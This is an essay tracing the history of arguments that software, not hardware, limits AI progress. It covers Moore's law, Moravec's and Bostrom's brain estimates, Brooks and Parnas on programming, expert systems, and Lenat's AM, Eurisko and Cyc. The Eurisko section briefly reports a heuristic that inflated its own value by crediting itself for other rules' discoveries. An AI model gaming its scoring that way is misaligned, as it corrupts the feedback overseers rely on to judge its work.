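# The track record of software bottleneck arguments against rapid AI progress

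## What the software bottleneck argument claims

The software bottleneck argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will advance slowly, however fast computers get, because people cannot produce the software it needs fast enough. Versions of it go back to the 1960s. Some came from engineers who knew from building AI systems how long the work took, and others from critics who thought the builders had promised too much. Many were responses to a rival approach to thinking about AI that starts from the growth of computing power. The dispute revived in the 2020s, when AI systems began to write software.

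### Moore's law and the hardware forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, calculated the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. The number was then about 50 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. That forecast proved correct, and in 1975 he revised the expected rate to a doubling every two years. His forecast became known as Moore's law. The Computer History Museum's short history of it, *1965*, calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry set its engineers the task of keeping it true.

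Moore counted components, but in arguments about AI his law usually refers more broadly to the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed restating it that way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The doubling time matters because computing power grows 32-fold in a decade if it doubles every two years, but about a thousandfold if it doubles every year.

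Predicting when faster chips will lead to AI also requires an estimate of how much computing a mind takes. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), bases its estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second. Moravec expected machines of that power to be cheap enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

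Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the signals each connection carries per second, and got about 10^17 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

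Moravec turned these hardware dates into dates for AI by claiming that, historically, AI programs have improved at about the pace at which AI researchers get faster computers. He thought this happened because faster hardware could take over some of the programmers' work. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on programmers to build detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once ordinary computers were ten times faster, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

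### The argument in steps

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, thought the evidence one-sided. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had long avoided because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They chose problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, where there is no particular reason to expect a faster processor to help. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given enormous computers overnight, but he still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions at the time. In the same exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that affordable hardware for human-level AI already existed, which left "merely" (his quotation marks) a small matter of programming.

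The software bottleneck argument takes that small matter seriously. At full strength it runs as follows:

1. Capable AI needs software as well as speed.
2. People must write that software, or enter the knowledge it uses.
3. People cannot do this work much faster than they do it now.
4. Machines cannot do it for them.
5. So growth in computing power will not bring rapid progress in AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument, and Bostrom stated it outright. He proposed getting around the remaining steps by copying the brain's learning rules and starting structure, which he guessed neuroscientists might work out by about 2012.

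The argument depends most on its fourth step, since without it people could hand the job over to machines. The best early defence of this step came from builders of AI. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) reviewed decades of work on machine learning, automatic programming (programs that write programs) and the understanding of ordinary language, and concluded that each approach was hard to scale up without a large stock of knowledge about the world. This makes the problem circular, because the machines that might relieve people of entering knowledge will not work well until people have entered a great deal of it. Doug Lenat was still hopeful, and set out in the Cyc project to have people enter the knowledge by hand, after which further learning should become easy. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was pessimistic. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he wrote that if computers are to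 design their own successors, "someone is going to have to write the software" that starts the process, and he saw no sign that people could.

Getting from the fourth step to the conclusion also requires an unstated assumption that the human work a task takes stays the same as computers speed up. Moravec's text-reading programs are a small counterexample. A faster machine can run a cruder program that learns more, which leaves people less to write. The first four steps could all look true in a given year and the conclusion could still fail a decade later, because cheaper computing had changed what kind of software was good enough.

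### Programming effort, bloat and hand-coding

People who make the argument often shift between three separate beliefs about what is wrong with software. The programming-effort premise is that people must write the software for AI and that their productivity rises slowly. The bloat premise is that software becomes slower, more tangled and harder to change as it grows, which uses up hardware gains. Lanier called this a "reverse Moore's Law". The hand-coding premise is that people must enter the knowledge an intelligent system needs, piece by piece. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true.

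If a hospital buys a tool that turns a plain description into a working program overnight, the programming-effort premise fails there. But each new version may still run slower than the last, and nurses may still have to type in, rule by rule, what the ward does when a patient refuses a drug.

A small firm could keep its tax program free of bloat for twenty years, with every release running faster than the one before on the same computer. Its programmers could still be no more productive than they were at the start, and its accountants could still be entering every change in the tax code by hand.

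A translation program might learn vocabulary and grammar from ten million pairs of sentences. The hand-coding premise is false for this program, because nobody entered a dictionary. But its engineers may still have needed years to write the learning code, and the surrounding code may grow until customers need a new computer every other year.

Evidence against one premise therefore doesn't weaken the others. Slow programming and hand-entered knowledge limit how much useful software people can produce, while bloat limits how much anyone gains from a faster computer. Bloat could have this effect even if good programmers were plentiful.

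### Brittleness, knowledge acquisition and training compute

Brittleness is the tendency of a program to fail outright on cases its builders did not foresee. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems "brittle". These are programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as rules. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no warning when a user took them past it. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections and did about as well as experts on the cases it was meant for. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

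Brittleness matters to the argument because a person has to repair the program for every unforeseen case. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is that putting human knowledge into a form a program can use is slow and expensive. MYCIN, for example, was finished before researchers understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. McCarthy noted that MYCIN would answer any mention of a new bacterium with "unrecognized response" until somebody added it. Lenat and colleagues identified brittleness and the amount of human labour as the main limits on building large software of any kind.

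The term "training compute" comes from a later period, when AI systems began to get most of their abilities from data. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates were speeds, measured in operations per second. Multiplying a speed by the running time gives a total, so a machine that performs 10^14 operations per second performs 10^20 in about twelve days. A developer can therefore raise training compute by buying more chips or running them for longer, even when chips do not improve.

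### Judging an old argument fairly

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases and distinguished dated predictions from conditional ones, treating plans and general claims about obstacles as further types. A dated prediction is easy to check if one notes which version is being checked, because authors revise their predictions. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted that in the 1970s he had estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply that in about ten years. By the late 1990s his estimate was a hundred times higher and his date was decades later.

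Conditional predictions are harder to score. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law would outpace the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". If such achievements arrived and AI then advanced quickly, the statement would still be true, but it would have misled readers who relied on it to expect slow progress. It seems fair to ask whether a conditional claim's author gave readers reason to think the condition would be met. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable version of an argument that evidence could refute, and they warn against reading a disliked argument too broadly or a favoured one too narrowly. Hedges also affect how a prediction should be scored. Bostrom's paper, which is easy to read as a forecast, set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, but in a 2008 note Bostrom put the chance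 of it by 2033 below one half.

The question of when AI will reach a given level is separate from how fast it will improve afterwards. Bostrom argued that brain-scale hardware would probably exist by 2025. He also argued that human-level AI, once built, would help to build better AI, so superintelligence would soon follow. He could be right about one claim and wrong about the other. For example, a shortage of human labour might delay capable AI for decades, then stop mattering if the new systems can do that work.

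An argument with a false premise can still reach a true conclusion. Someone who said in 1985 that no machine would hold a fluent conversation by 2000, because nobody could type in enough knowledge, was right about the date but not necessarily about the reason. Several explanations fit the slow progress of the 1970s and 1980s equally well. Moravec blamed weak computers. McCarthy, as Moravec recalled, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked some theoretical breakthroughs, worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Lenat blamed missing knowledge. Slow progress on its own is therefore weak evidence for a software bottleneck.

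A correct hardware forecast proves little about AI. In October 2005 Bostrom recorded that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, within the range of dates he had given, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This supports the software bottleneck argument less than it seems to, because he had said from the start that AI researchers might wait up to ten years more for machines that powerful.

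A forecaster's standing is an uncertain guide to accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which the founders of AI expected quick advances, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attacks on the field. By every reasonable measure available at the time, the founders should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus turned out to be closer to the truth. It would be rash to infer that expertise is worthless. The same paper repeats Armstrong and Sotala's earlier finding that experts' AI timelines look just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala both accepted.

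Published arguments are also a selected sample. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives reasons to expect that people publish early dates for human-level AI more readily than late ones, though the effect on the median date appears to be less than a decade. Optimism also draws people into the work. According to the group's *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, researchers who aim at general AI give dates around two decades earlier than other AI researchers.

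Both biases leave fewer doubters in the record. One reason AI Impacts offers is that people tend to state the beliefs they think others do not share, and this probably applies especially to the software bottleneck. A programmer in 1975 who assumed that AI would have to wait for the software may have thought it too obvious to write down. The doubters who did publish were often famous, provocative, or had a project to fund, so the share of them who turned out right is weak evidence of how often the quieter ones were right.

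## The software crisis and the cost of expert systems, 1968 to 1987

The programming-effort premise came from people outside AI who had built operating systems, telephone exchanges and other large programs, and had seen those projects run late.

### The Garmisch conference

In October 1968 more than fifty software users, manufacturers and academics met in Garmisch, Germany, for a conference sponsored by NATO's science committee. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the conference report, consists largely of direct quotations from the discussions. Several speakers described a "software crisis" or "software gap", meaning that large programs arrived late, cost more than planned and did less than their makers had promised.

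A prominent example was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. Edward David of Bell Laboratories reported that, according to IBM's head, T. J. Watson, it cost over 50 million dollars a year and took at least 5,000 person-years of work. David also said that software resembling earlier software usually came within 10 to 30 per cent of the estimated effort, but software involving new concepts was likely to take 2.5 to 4 times as much as planned. Most AI programs of the time involved new concepts. Lenat and colleagues later wrote that the standard method of working from a detailed specification had been of little use in AI because the field takes on ill-structured problems.

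John Harr, also of Bell, gave figures for four programming jobs on the No. 1 ESS, a computer-controlled telephone exchange. The figures cover each job from design to a working program.

| Job | Programmers | Years | Person-years | Program words | Words per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational programs | 83 | 4 | 101 | 52,000 | 515 |
| Maintenance programs | 60 | 4 | 81 | 51,000 | 630 |
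| Compiler | 9 | 2¼ | 17 | 38,000 | 2,230 |
| Translation data assembler | 13 | 2½ | 11 | 25,000 | 2,270 |

Assuming 250 working days a year, the operational programmers each finished about two words of program a day and the compiler writers about nine. Team size may explain part of the gap, but the large teams also had to run a live exchange, so the figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

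Some participants disliked the talk of crisis. Kolence said that large systems were in trouble but sorting and payroll programs were not. Hastings, who worked with a group of large installations running OS/360, found their users reasonably satisfied. Naur and Randell warned that their report tended to understate the field's achievements. Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, argues that the organisers combined a greatly exaggerated account of the crisis with their own recipes for solving it. Randell (2018), in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering or The View from Garmisch*, noted that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, had been very successful, while some large one-off projects still had much the same problems as before. The conference is therefore good evidence that large programs of a new kind were slow to write and hard to plan, but weak evidence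 about programming in general.

### Why adding programmers makes a late project later

At Garmisch John Buxton cast doubt on hiring more programmers, the obvious remedy for slow programming, when he said that putting more than twenty on one project was usually disastrous. Alan Perlis answered that the subject would die unless people learned to build systems with hundreds or thousands of programmers. Fred Brooks, who had managed the OS/360 project during its design, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why large teams disappoint.

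He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. Programmers do have to talk to each other. Each of n programmers has n − 1 colleagues, so counting every pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 links. A team of 5 has 10 links, while a team of 50, with ten times the people, has 1,225, more than 120 times as many.

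Suppose that each link between two team members takes up 4 per cent of one person's month. The team of 5 loses 0.4 of its 5 person-months and has 4.6 left for programming. The team of 50 loses 49 of its 50 and has one left. Output peaks at about 25 people, who get 13 person-months of work done, less than three times as much as the team of 5. The 4 per cent is invented, but with any fixed amount of time per link, output rises, levels off and then falls as the team grows.

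This is a worst case, because it assumes that every part of the program must be coordinated separately with every other part. Designers can cut the number of links by dividing a program into modules, so that the people working on one need to know little about the rest. Every newcomer still needs training, however.

In Brooks's example, a manager assigns three people to a job of 12 person-months, due in four months, but the first month's work takes two months. Nine person-months remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people do planned work that month, and seven person-months remain at the end of it. Five people can do five of those in the last month. The manager also has to divide the work five ways instead of three, which wastes some of what the team has done and lengthens testing. The product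 ends up about as late as if the manager had added nobody. Brooks summed this up, "oversimplifying outrageously", as a law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

For AI, this means a government or company could not expect to get a large program sooner just by paying for more people. But the law applies to one team building one product. Fifty groups that each try a different idea need little communication with one another, and much research is organised that way.

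### Essential and accidental difficulty

The other hope was better tools. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) borrowed terms from Aristotle to divide the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties are in working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together. The accidental ones come from how programmers have to express that design, such as in an awkward programming language or with long waits for time on the computer.

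A payroll program shows the difference. Someone has to find out how the firm treats overtime, sick leave and workers who change grade mid-month, and the rules are complicated because people made them up over many years. A good programming language spares the programmer from deciding where in memory to keep each number, but no language makes the payroll rules simpler.

Brooks thought that the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulty. High-level languages, for example, let programmers write in something closer to algebra or English than to machine code, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The share of effort that is still accidental limits further gains of this sort. If that share is a, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − a), which is a factor of 2 if a is one half and a factor of 10 only if a is nine tenths. Brooks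 believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would put the limit below 2.

From this he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years, though he expected many innovations pursued together to do so. His forecast was pessimistic compared with the record of hardware, whose performance for a given price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, or about a hundredfold per decade. He wrote that the anomaly was the speed of hardware progress, not the slowness of software.

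Brooks wrote in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, in March 1995, that the decade had a year left and "my prediction seems safe". He was judging his own prediction, and he admitted that he had done no research on software engineering since 1986, though he had consulted friends in the field. "No Silver Bullet" also claims, with no time limit, that the nature of software makes a silver bullet unlikely ever to appear. One decade without a silver bullet is little evidence for that claim. The claim depends on the assumption that people will keep doing the conceptual work, which the AI coding agents of the 2020s have tested.

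Brooks also wrote that firms could avoid the problem by buying software instead of writing it. He pointed out that if n customers use copies of the same program, its developers' productivity is in effect multiplied by n. Cheaper hardware had made buyers more willing to accept standard software. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer might pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not afford that, and changed the firm's payroll procedure to suit a standard package. Copying matters to the software bottleneck argument because slow programming can delay the first capable AI system but does little to delay copies of it.

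### Missile defence and automatic programming

The computer scientist David Parnas made a more severe case. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to build a defence against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the programme's software.

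His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In an analogue device such as an amplifier, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers who keep it within its normal range can rule out surprises. In software, one altered digit can send a program down a path that nobody has tried. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but engineers build them from many copies of small circuits and can test each circuit completely. Software seldom has such repetition, and it has far too many possible cases to test.

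Programmers work by trial and error, correcting a program as failures turn up in use. This would not be possible with a missile defence, because its builders could not know the enemy's decoys in advance, test the system in realistic conditions, or have time to repair it during an attack. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and did not expect 20 more years of research to change this. He had seen how slowly better methods spread. In 1977 two US Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild an existing real-time program using the best academic ideas. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still running in 1985.

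In a letter drafted a month after the resignation, McCarthy (1985) rejected this kind of reasoning without naming Parnas. An official study had estimated that the missile-defence program would need 6 to 10 million instructions. McCarthy answered that AT&T's telephone-switching program had 50 million lines and about three times as many interconnections, and that it had worked well from the moment it entered service. He added that engineers could prove parts of a program correct and simulate conditions harsher than a real attack.

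The comparison is a good reply to anyone who says that a program of that size is impossible, but a weaker reply to Parnas's argument about testing. Telephone engineers knew what a call looked like, had earlier exchanges to learn from and could correct faults after an exchange entered service. Harr had told the Garmisch conference that his team planned for their exchange to go live with errors still in it, and that it had done so.

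Parnas's case also depends on the requirement that the system work the first time anyone uses it. A translation or chess program can be useful while making mistakes that its builders correct later. His argument is therefore better evidence about which jobs people should entrust to software than about how quickly AI can improve.

Parnas's essay on automatic programming bears more directly on whether machines could take over the work. He traced the phrase to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, written when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. Gorn's "automatic" system would have let them write a short code and leave the punching to the computer. Later the phrase meant translating a language such as Fortran into machine code. Parnas concluded that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one then available. People still had to describe how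 to solve the problem, and when they described only the problem itself, the resulting program was usually "woefully inefficient".

Brooks largely agreed, but gave exceptions. Programs that generate sorting routines worked well, and some systems could choose a method for solving a given differential equation. In these cases a few numbers described the problem, experts already knew many methods, and they had worked out explicit rules for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard to imagine how such techniques could extend to ordinary software. That was a fair assessment of the methods of 1986, but difficulty imagining a method is weak evidence that none exists. Parnas's history can also be read more hopefully. Each new level of language took over work programmers had done by hand, and one of those steps produced the fivefold gain that Brooks reported.

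### How an expert system works

In the mid-1980s, expert systems were the most widely applied form of AI. Brooks described their two main parts as a rule base and an inference engine. The rule base consists mostly of statements of the form "if this is so, then conclude that". The inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. Builders can reuse one engine in many fields by changing only the rules.

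Suppose a computer maker wants a program that completes customers' orders. An engineer supplies three rules:

1. If the order includes a disk drive and no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If the order includes more circuit boards than the cabinet has slots, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes two cabinets and one power supply, add a power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet whose slots are already full. The engine compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule, finds that only the first rule applies, and adds a controller. The controller is a circuit board, so there are now more boards than slots, and on the next pass the second rule adds a second cabinet. The third rule then adds a power supply. No rule applies after that, so the engine stops. If the customer asks why the bill includes a second power supply, the program can trace it back through the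 rules to the disk drive.

The next year the company sells a drive with a controller built in. The first rule now adds an unnecessary part, which sets off the other two rules. Somebody has to notice the mistake and write an exception. This takes a minute with three rules, but with thousands, the person making the change may not know which other rules relied on the old behaviour.

Getting the rules was also difficult. Builders interviewed an expert, wrote down the expert's rules, ran the program on test cases and went back to the expert with its mistakes. The engineer in the example might say that every drive needs a controller, and remember the exceptions only when shown a wrong order. Brooks thought it was hard to find experts who know why they do things and can explain it, and hard to develop efficient ways of drawing out what they know. Parnas was harsher, writing that the rules people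 give turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and that adding a rule for each failure produces a program whose behaviour is hard to predict.

### Feigenbaum's bottleneck and Digital's configuration program

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, ran into these difficulties earlier than most. From 1965 he worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and its builders had to get much of its knowledge from chemists. Brooks paraphrased Feigenbaum as saying that the power of expert systems comes from ever-richer knowledge bases rather than ever-fancier inference. If so, progress depends on how quickly people can add to the knowledge base. By the late 1970s Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field.

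Lenat and colleagues noted that builders often saved some labour by finding an existing rule similar to the one they needed, copying it and editing the copy. This works better as the rule base grows and close matches become more likely, but a system with a couple of hundred entries has few rules worth copying. That observation was part of Lenat's case for entering common sense by hand in Cyc.

The best-known expert system in commercial use was R1, later called XCON, which Digital Equipment used to configure its VAX computers. Parnas complained that every discussion of expert systems cited it as the one program that people other than its developer used on real problems. He doubted that the task needed AI, since VAX computers consist of well-understood parts. He had also read a paper reporting that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare", poorly understood and hard to change.

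That remark is second-hand, comes from a hostile critic, and includes no count of rules, changes or staff. It is still plausible, because a computer maker's products change constantly and each change can make old rules wrong. The program's success is also relevant, because a company found hand-entered knowledge worth using in a narrow field where the facts were on record and its own engineers knew the answers. Common sense is not limited to a narrow field, and no engineering department has a record of it.

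### Systems that learn

By 1987 there was a strong case against hand-written AI, though it was based mostly on the testimony of experienced people, with little measurement. Programmers wrote code slowly, large teams lost much of their time to coordination, and growing rule bases needed constant repair. None of this evidence came from programs that learned their behaviour from data.

Parnas came close to saying so. He distinguished AI-1, a set of problems, from AI-2, the technique of copying experts' rules. A program that recognised speech using probability theory would count only as AI-1, and the best AI-1 work he had seen did not use rules. His criticism of expert systems therefore did not apply to statistical methods, but he doubted that those methods had much in common. He thought most of the good work was specific to one problem, and Brooks agreed that the techniques for recognising speech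 seemed to share little with those for recognising images. If that remained true, people would have to build a separate solution for every ability, and the programming-effort premise would hold for learning systems too. The premise would fail if one method could learn many different things, but nobody had shown that on a large scale by 1987.

Learning also changes specification, which Brooks considered the hardest part of building software. A person who cannot state the rules for recognising a face can still label photographs of faces. This eases Feigenbaum's bottleneck, since the expert has to give correct answers but no longer has to explain them. People must still decide what counts as a correct answer and find enough examples. Parnas's objection about trust also still applies, because nobody can test a learned program on every case either.

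Brooks recommended that programmers grow software instead of building it. His model was the brain, whose secret, he said, was that it is "grown, not built". He meant that a team should get a bare skeleton of a program running and then add to it piece by piece. He found that teams in his classes could grow far more complex programs in four months than they could build. The programmers still wrote every piece. When he considered how faster computers could help them, he looked at tasks such as editing and compiling, and concluded that a machine ten times as fast would still leave thinking as the main activity of a programmer's day. He did not consider using the extra speed to let the program adjust itself.

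## Cyc and the attempt to enter common sense by hand, 1984 to 2023

Developers of expert systems in the 1980s entered knowledge by hand, one subject at a time. Doug Lenat wanted to enter all of common sense once, and have machines learn the rest. He started the Cyc project in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023, which makes it the longest test of the premise that common sense can be coded by hand. He turned to hand entry after two of his own programs, which made discoveries from a small starting stock of knowledge, stopped finding anything new.

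### AM and Eurisko

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's 1976 doctoral project. According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of Lenat's work, AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next. Each concept was a record with fields such as definition, examples and generalisations. AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task had reasons with numerical values, and AM always ran the task with the highest total. Heuristics that fitted the task could then fill in a field, create a concept or add tasks.

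One of AM's heuristics was to try looser versions of conditions that are rarely true. For example, two lists picked at random are rarely equal, so AM might loosen equality to "starts with the same item", which is not much use, or "has the same length", which leads towards the idea of number. In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched it run and named the concepts he recognised.

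AM then stopped making discoveries and drifted into trivial arithmetic, finally printing a warning that no task on its list had a priority above 200. Lenat estimated that each good discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and that each heuristic helped with about 24 discoveries. On those figures, 250 heuristics make 6,000 contributions, enough for 250 discoveries. AM could not exceed that limit because it could not write new heuristics.

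Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that some heuristics could modify others. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the role-playing game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants chose about 20 large ships. After about 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. It won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

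Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win, because every morning he had deleted Eurisko's bad heuristics and added better ones. Liu points out that the opponent in the final round had reached much the same design without Eurisko. The program also needed supervision, since one heuristic rose to almost the highest possible value by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something good.

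Eurisko's heuristics about heuristics let it make more discoveries from the same amount of hand-written material, but it eventually ran out too. Lenat concluded that people don't run out because they can fall back on general knowledge, or on analogies with distant subjects, when their specialized knowledge fails. Lenat and colleagues gave the example of a doctor thinking of an infection as an enemy to contain. A machine would need a large stock of such knowledge before it could keep learning on its own.

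This was a lot to conclude from two programs by one designer. Lenat never published the code of either, and in 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his descriptions of AM were too vague to show which parts produced its results. Lenat conceded in a reply written with John Seely Brown that the way he had coded basic notions such as "similar to" had given AM a good deal of hidden knowledge about mathematics. AM also received no outside data, since it worked by varying concepts it already had. Such a program will probably stop making discoveries sooner or later, and a steady supply of data might solve that problem as well as a store of common sense would.

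In a 1995 article, also titled *CYC*, Lenat argued against relying on data. He compared "The box is in the pen" with "The pen is in the box". Readers know which sentence is about a writing pen because they know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and Lenat thought statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. The problem behind Cyc was circular, because a machine needed common sense to read and so could not get it by reading.

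### How Cyc stores a fact and draws an inference

The first version of Cyc stored knowledge in frames, which are records for single concepts, with slots that hold facts about them. The team began with an encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel, which described it as hard, grey and porous. They made a frame called Coke with slots for its colour, hardness and porosity. Coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel, so the hardness entry had to state that the comparison was with other solid fuels.

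Next, the team moved each fact to the most general frame for which it held. An early frame for irrigation contained a long description of how water gets from one place to another. Most of the description applied to all transport, so the team moved that part to a frame called Transporting, from which Irrigating could inherit it. Frames for evaporation, clouds and rain then took little work.

The hardest step was to write down what the encyclopedia had left out because every reader knows it. Lenat's best-known example came from McCarthy and has two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, though neither sentence mentions this. To reach the same conclusions, a program needs several general rules:

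1. People react to an event only if they are aware of it. Wellington reacted, so he was aware of Napoleon's death.
2. To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it. So Wellington was alive after Napoleon died.
3. People live for one continuous stretch of time. So Wellington outlived Napoleon.
4. Nobody can be in two places at once. Wellington was in Europe, so he did not witness the death and must have heard of it.

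The program also needs to infer that Wellington would probably hear the news. Lenat and colleagues listed seven more facts for this, including that the activities of famous people are widely publicised, that rivals take an interest in one another, and that European countries had long had regular communications. Nobody would expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died that day. The team then asked why people pass on news at all, and began a chart of human goals that ranged from survival to curiosity and self-importance. By a later account, they filled sheets of paper along perhaps 150 feet of wall with the concepts behind these two sentences and the links between them.

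Cyc was supposed to make programs less brittle. Suppose a medical expert system has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have this symptom?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has it. Cyc would work out when the rule fails by looking up the steps of asking a question. Communication requires that the listener understand and that the speaker want to convey the message, and remembering requires an accurate memory. Negating each requirement gives an exception: the patient may have misunderstood the question, lied or misremembered. Lenat and colleagues offered this example as an illustration and reported no test of it on cases.

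By 1995 Lenat had found frames awkward for statements about three things at once, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for statements about beliefs. He replaced them with a language based on formal logic, in which Wellington's first rule reads roughly "for any person x and event e, if x reacts to e, then x is aware of e". Most entries hold only by default and within a context. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, though a heart is visible during heart surgery.

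### The arithmetic of the 1985 plan

Under the 1985 plan, a small group of researchers would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the other 99 per cent, about 30,000 articles, by copying the closest existing entry and editing it. To add Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed.

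Most of the articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, which they called conservative. At that rate, the articles would take 30,000 person-days, or 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. Finishing in five years would take 30 people, well within the planned staff. The estimate excluded the researchers' own slower work in the first phase. It also depended on the choice of book. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so encoding it at the same rate would have taken 6,750 person-years.

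The most important figure was a guess about how quickly the need for new common-sense frames would fall. In autumn 1985 the average article required dozens of them. The team expected the number to fall to about 0.1 per article after a few thousand articles, because the entry for lions would contain almost everything needed to understand the entry for panthers. At that rate, 30,000 articles would require 3,000 new frames, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article.

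The plan deserves credit for stating what would count as failure. Lenat and colleagues wrote that if the number of new common-sense frames did not fall, the entry staff would need new tools and the knowledge might need to be reorganised. If the first 400 articles were still out of reach after a few years, the team would rethink the whole project.

The team also assumed that AI already understood enough about representation and inference, and that nobody had done the work. The project's later history counts against this. When the team changed languages around 1990, they had to re-enter much of what they had. Their general-purpose reasoning program proved too slow on so large a knowledge base, so they wrote separate programs for narrow kinds of problems. Liu counts 2 of these in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, switched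 off the general-purpose program. People therefore had to supply much of the reasoning by hand, as well as the knowledge.

### Forecasts of when learning would take over

Lenat compared the project to priming a pump, after which knowledge would flow in without people entering it. His forecasts, most of them as reported by Liu, can be compared with what the team had entered at the time.

| Year | Entered by then | Forecast |
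|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First few articles | Desk encyclopedia complete, or nearly so, in about a decade |
| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Pump primed by 1995 |
| 1991 | Not given | Break-even at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions | "Very high" hopes for machine learning in the next ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 10 million in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 |
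| 2015 | 15 million assertions | Pump 95 per cent primed |

Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the project as on schedule in their 1990 midterm report, but the team had changed its goal from encoding encyclopedia articles to encoding what encyclopedias leave unsaid. The change was a sensible response to examples like Wellington's sadness. It also removed the clearest test of the 0.1 forecast, because the team no longer worked through the articles one after another.

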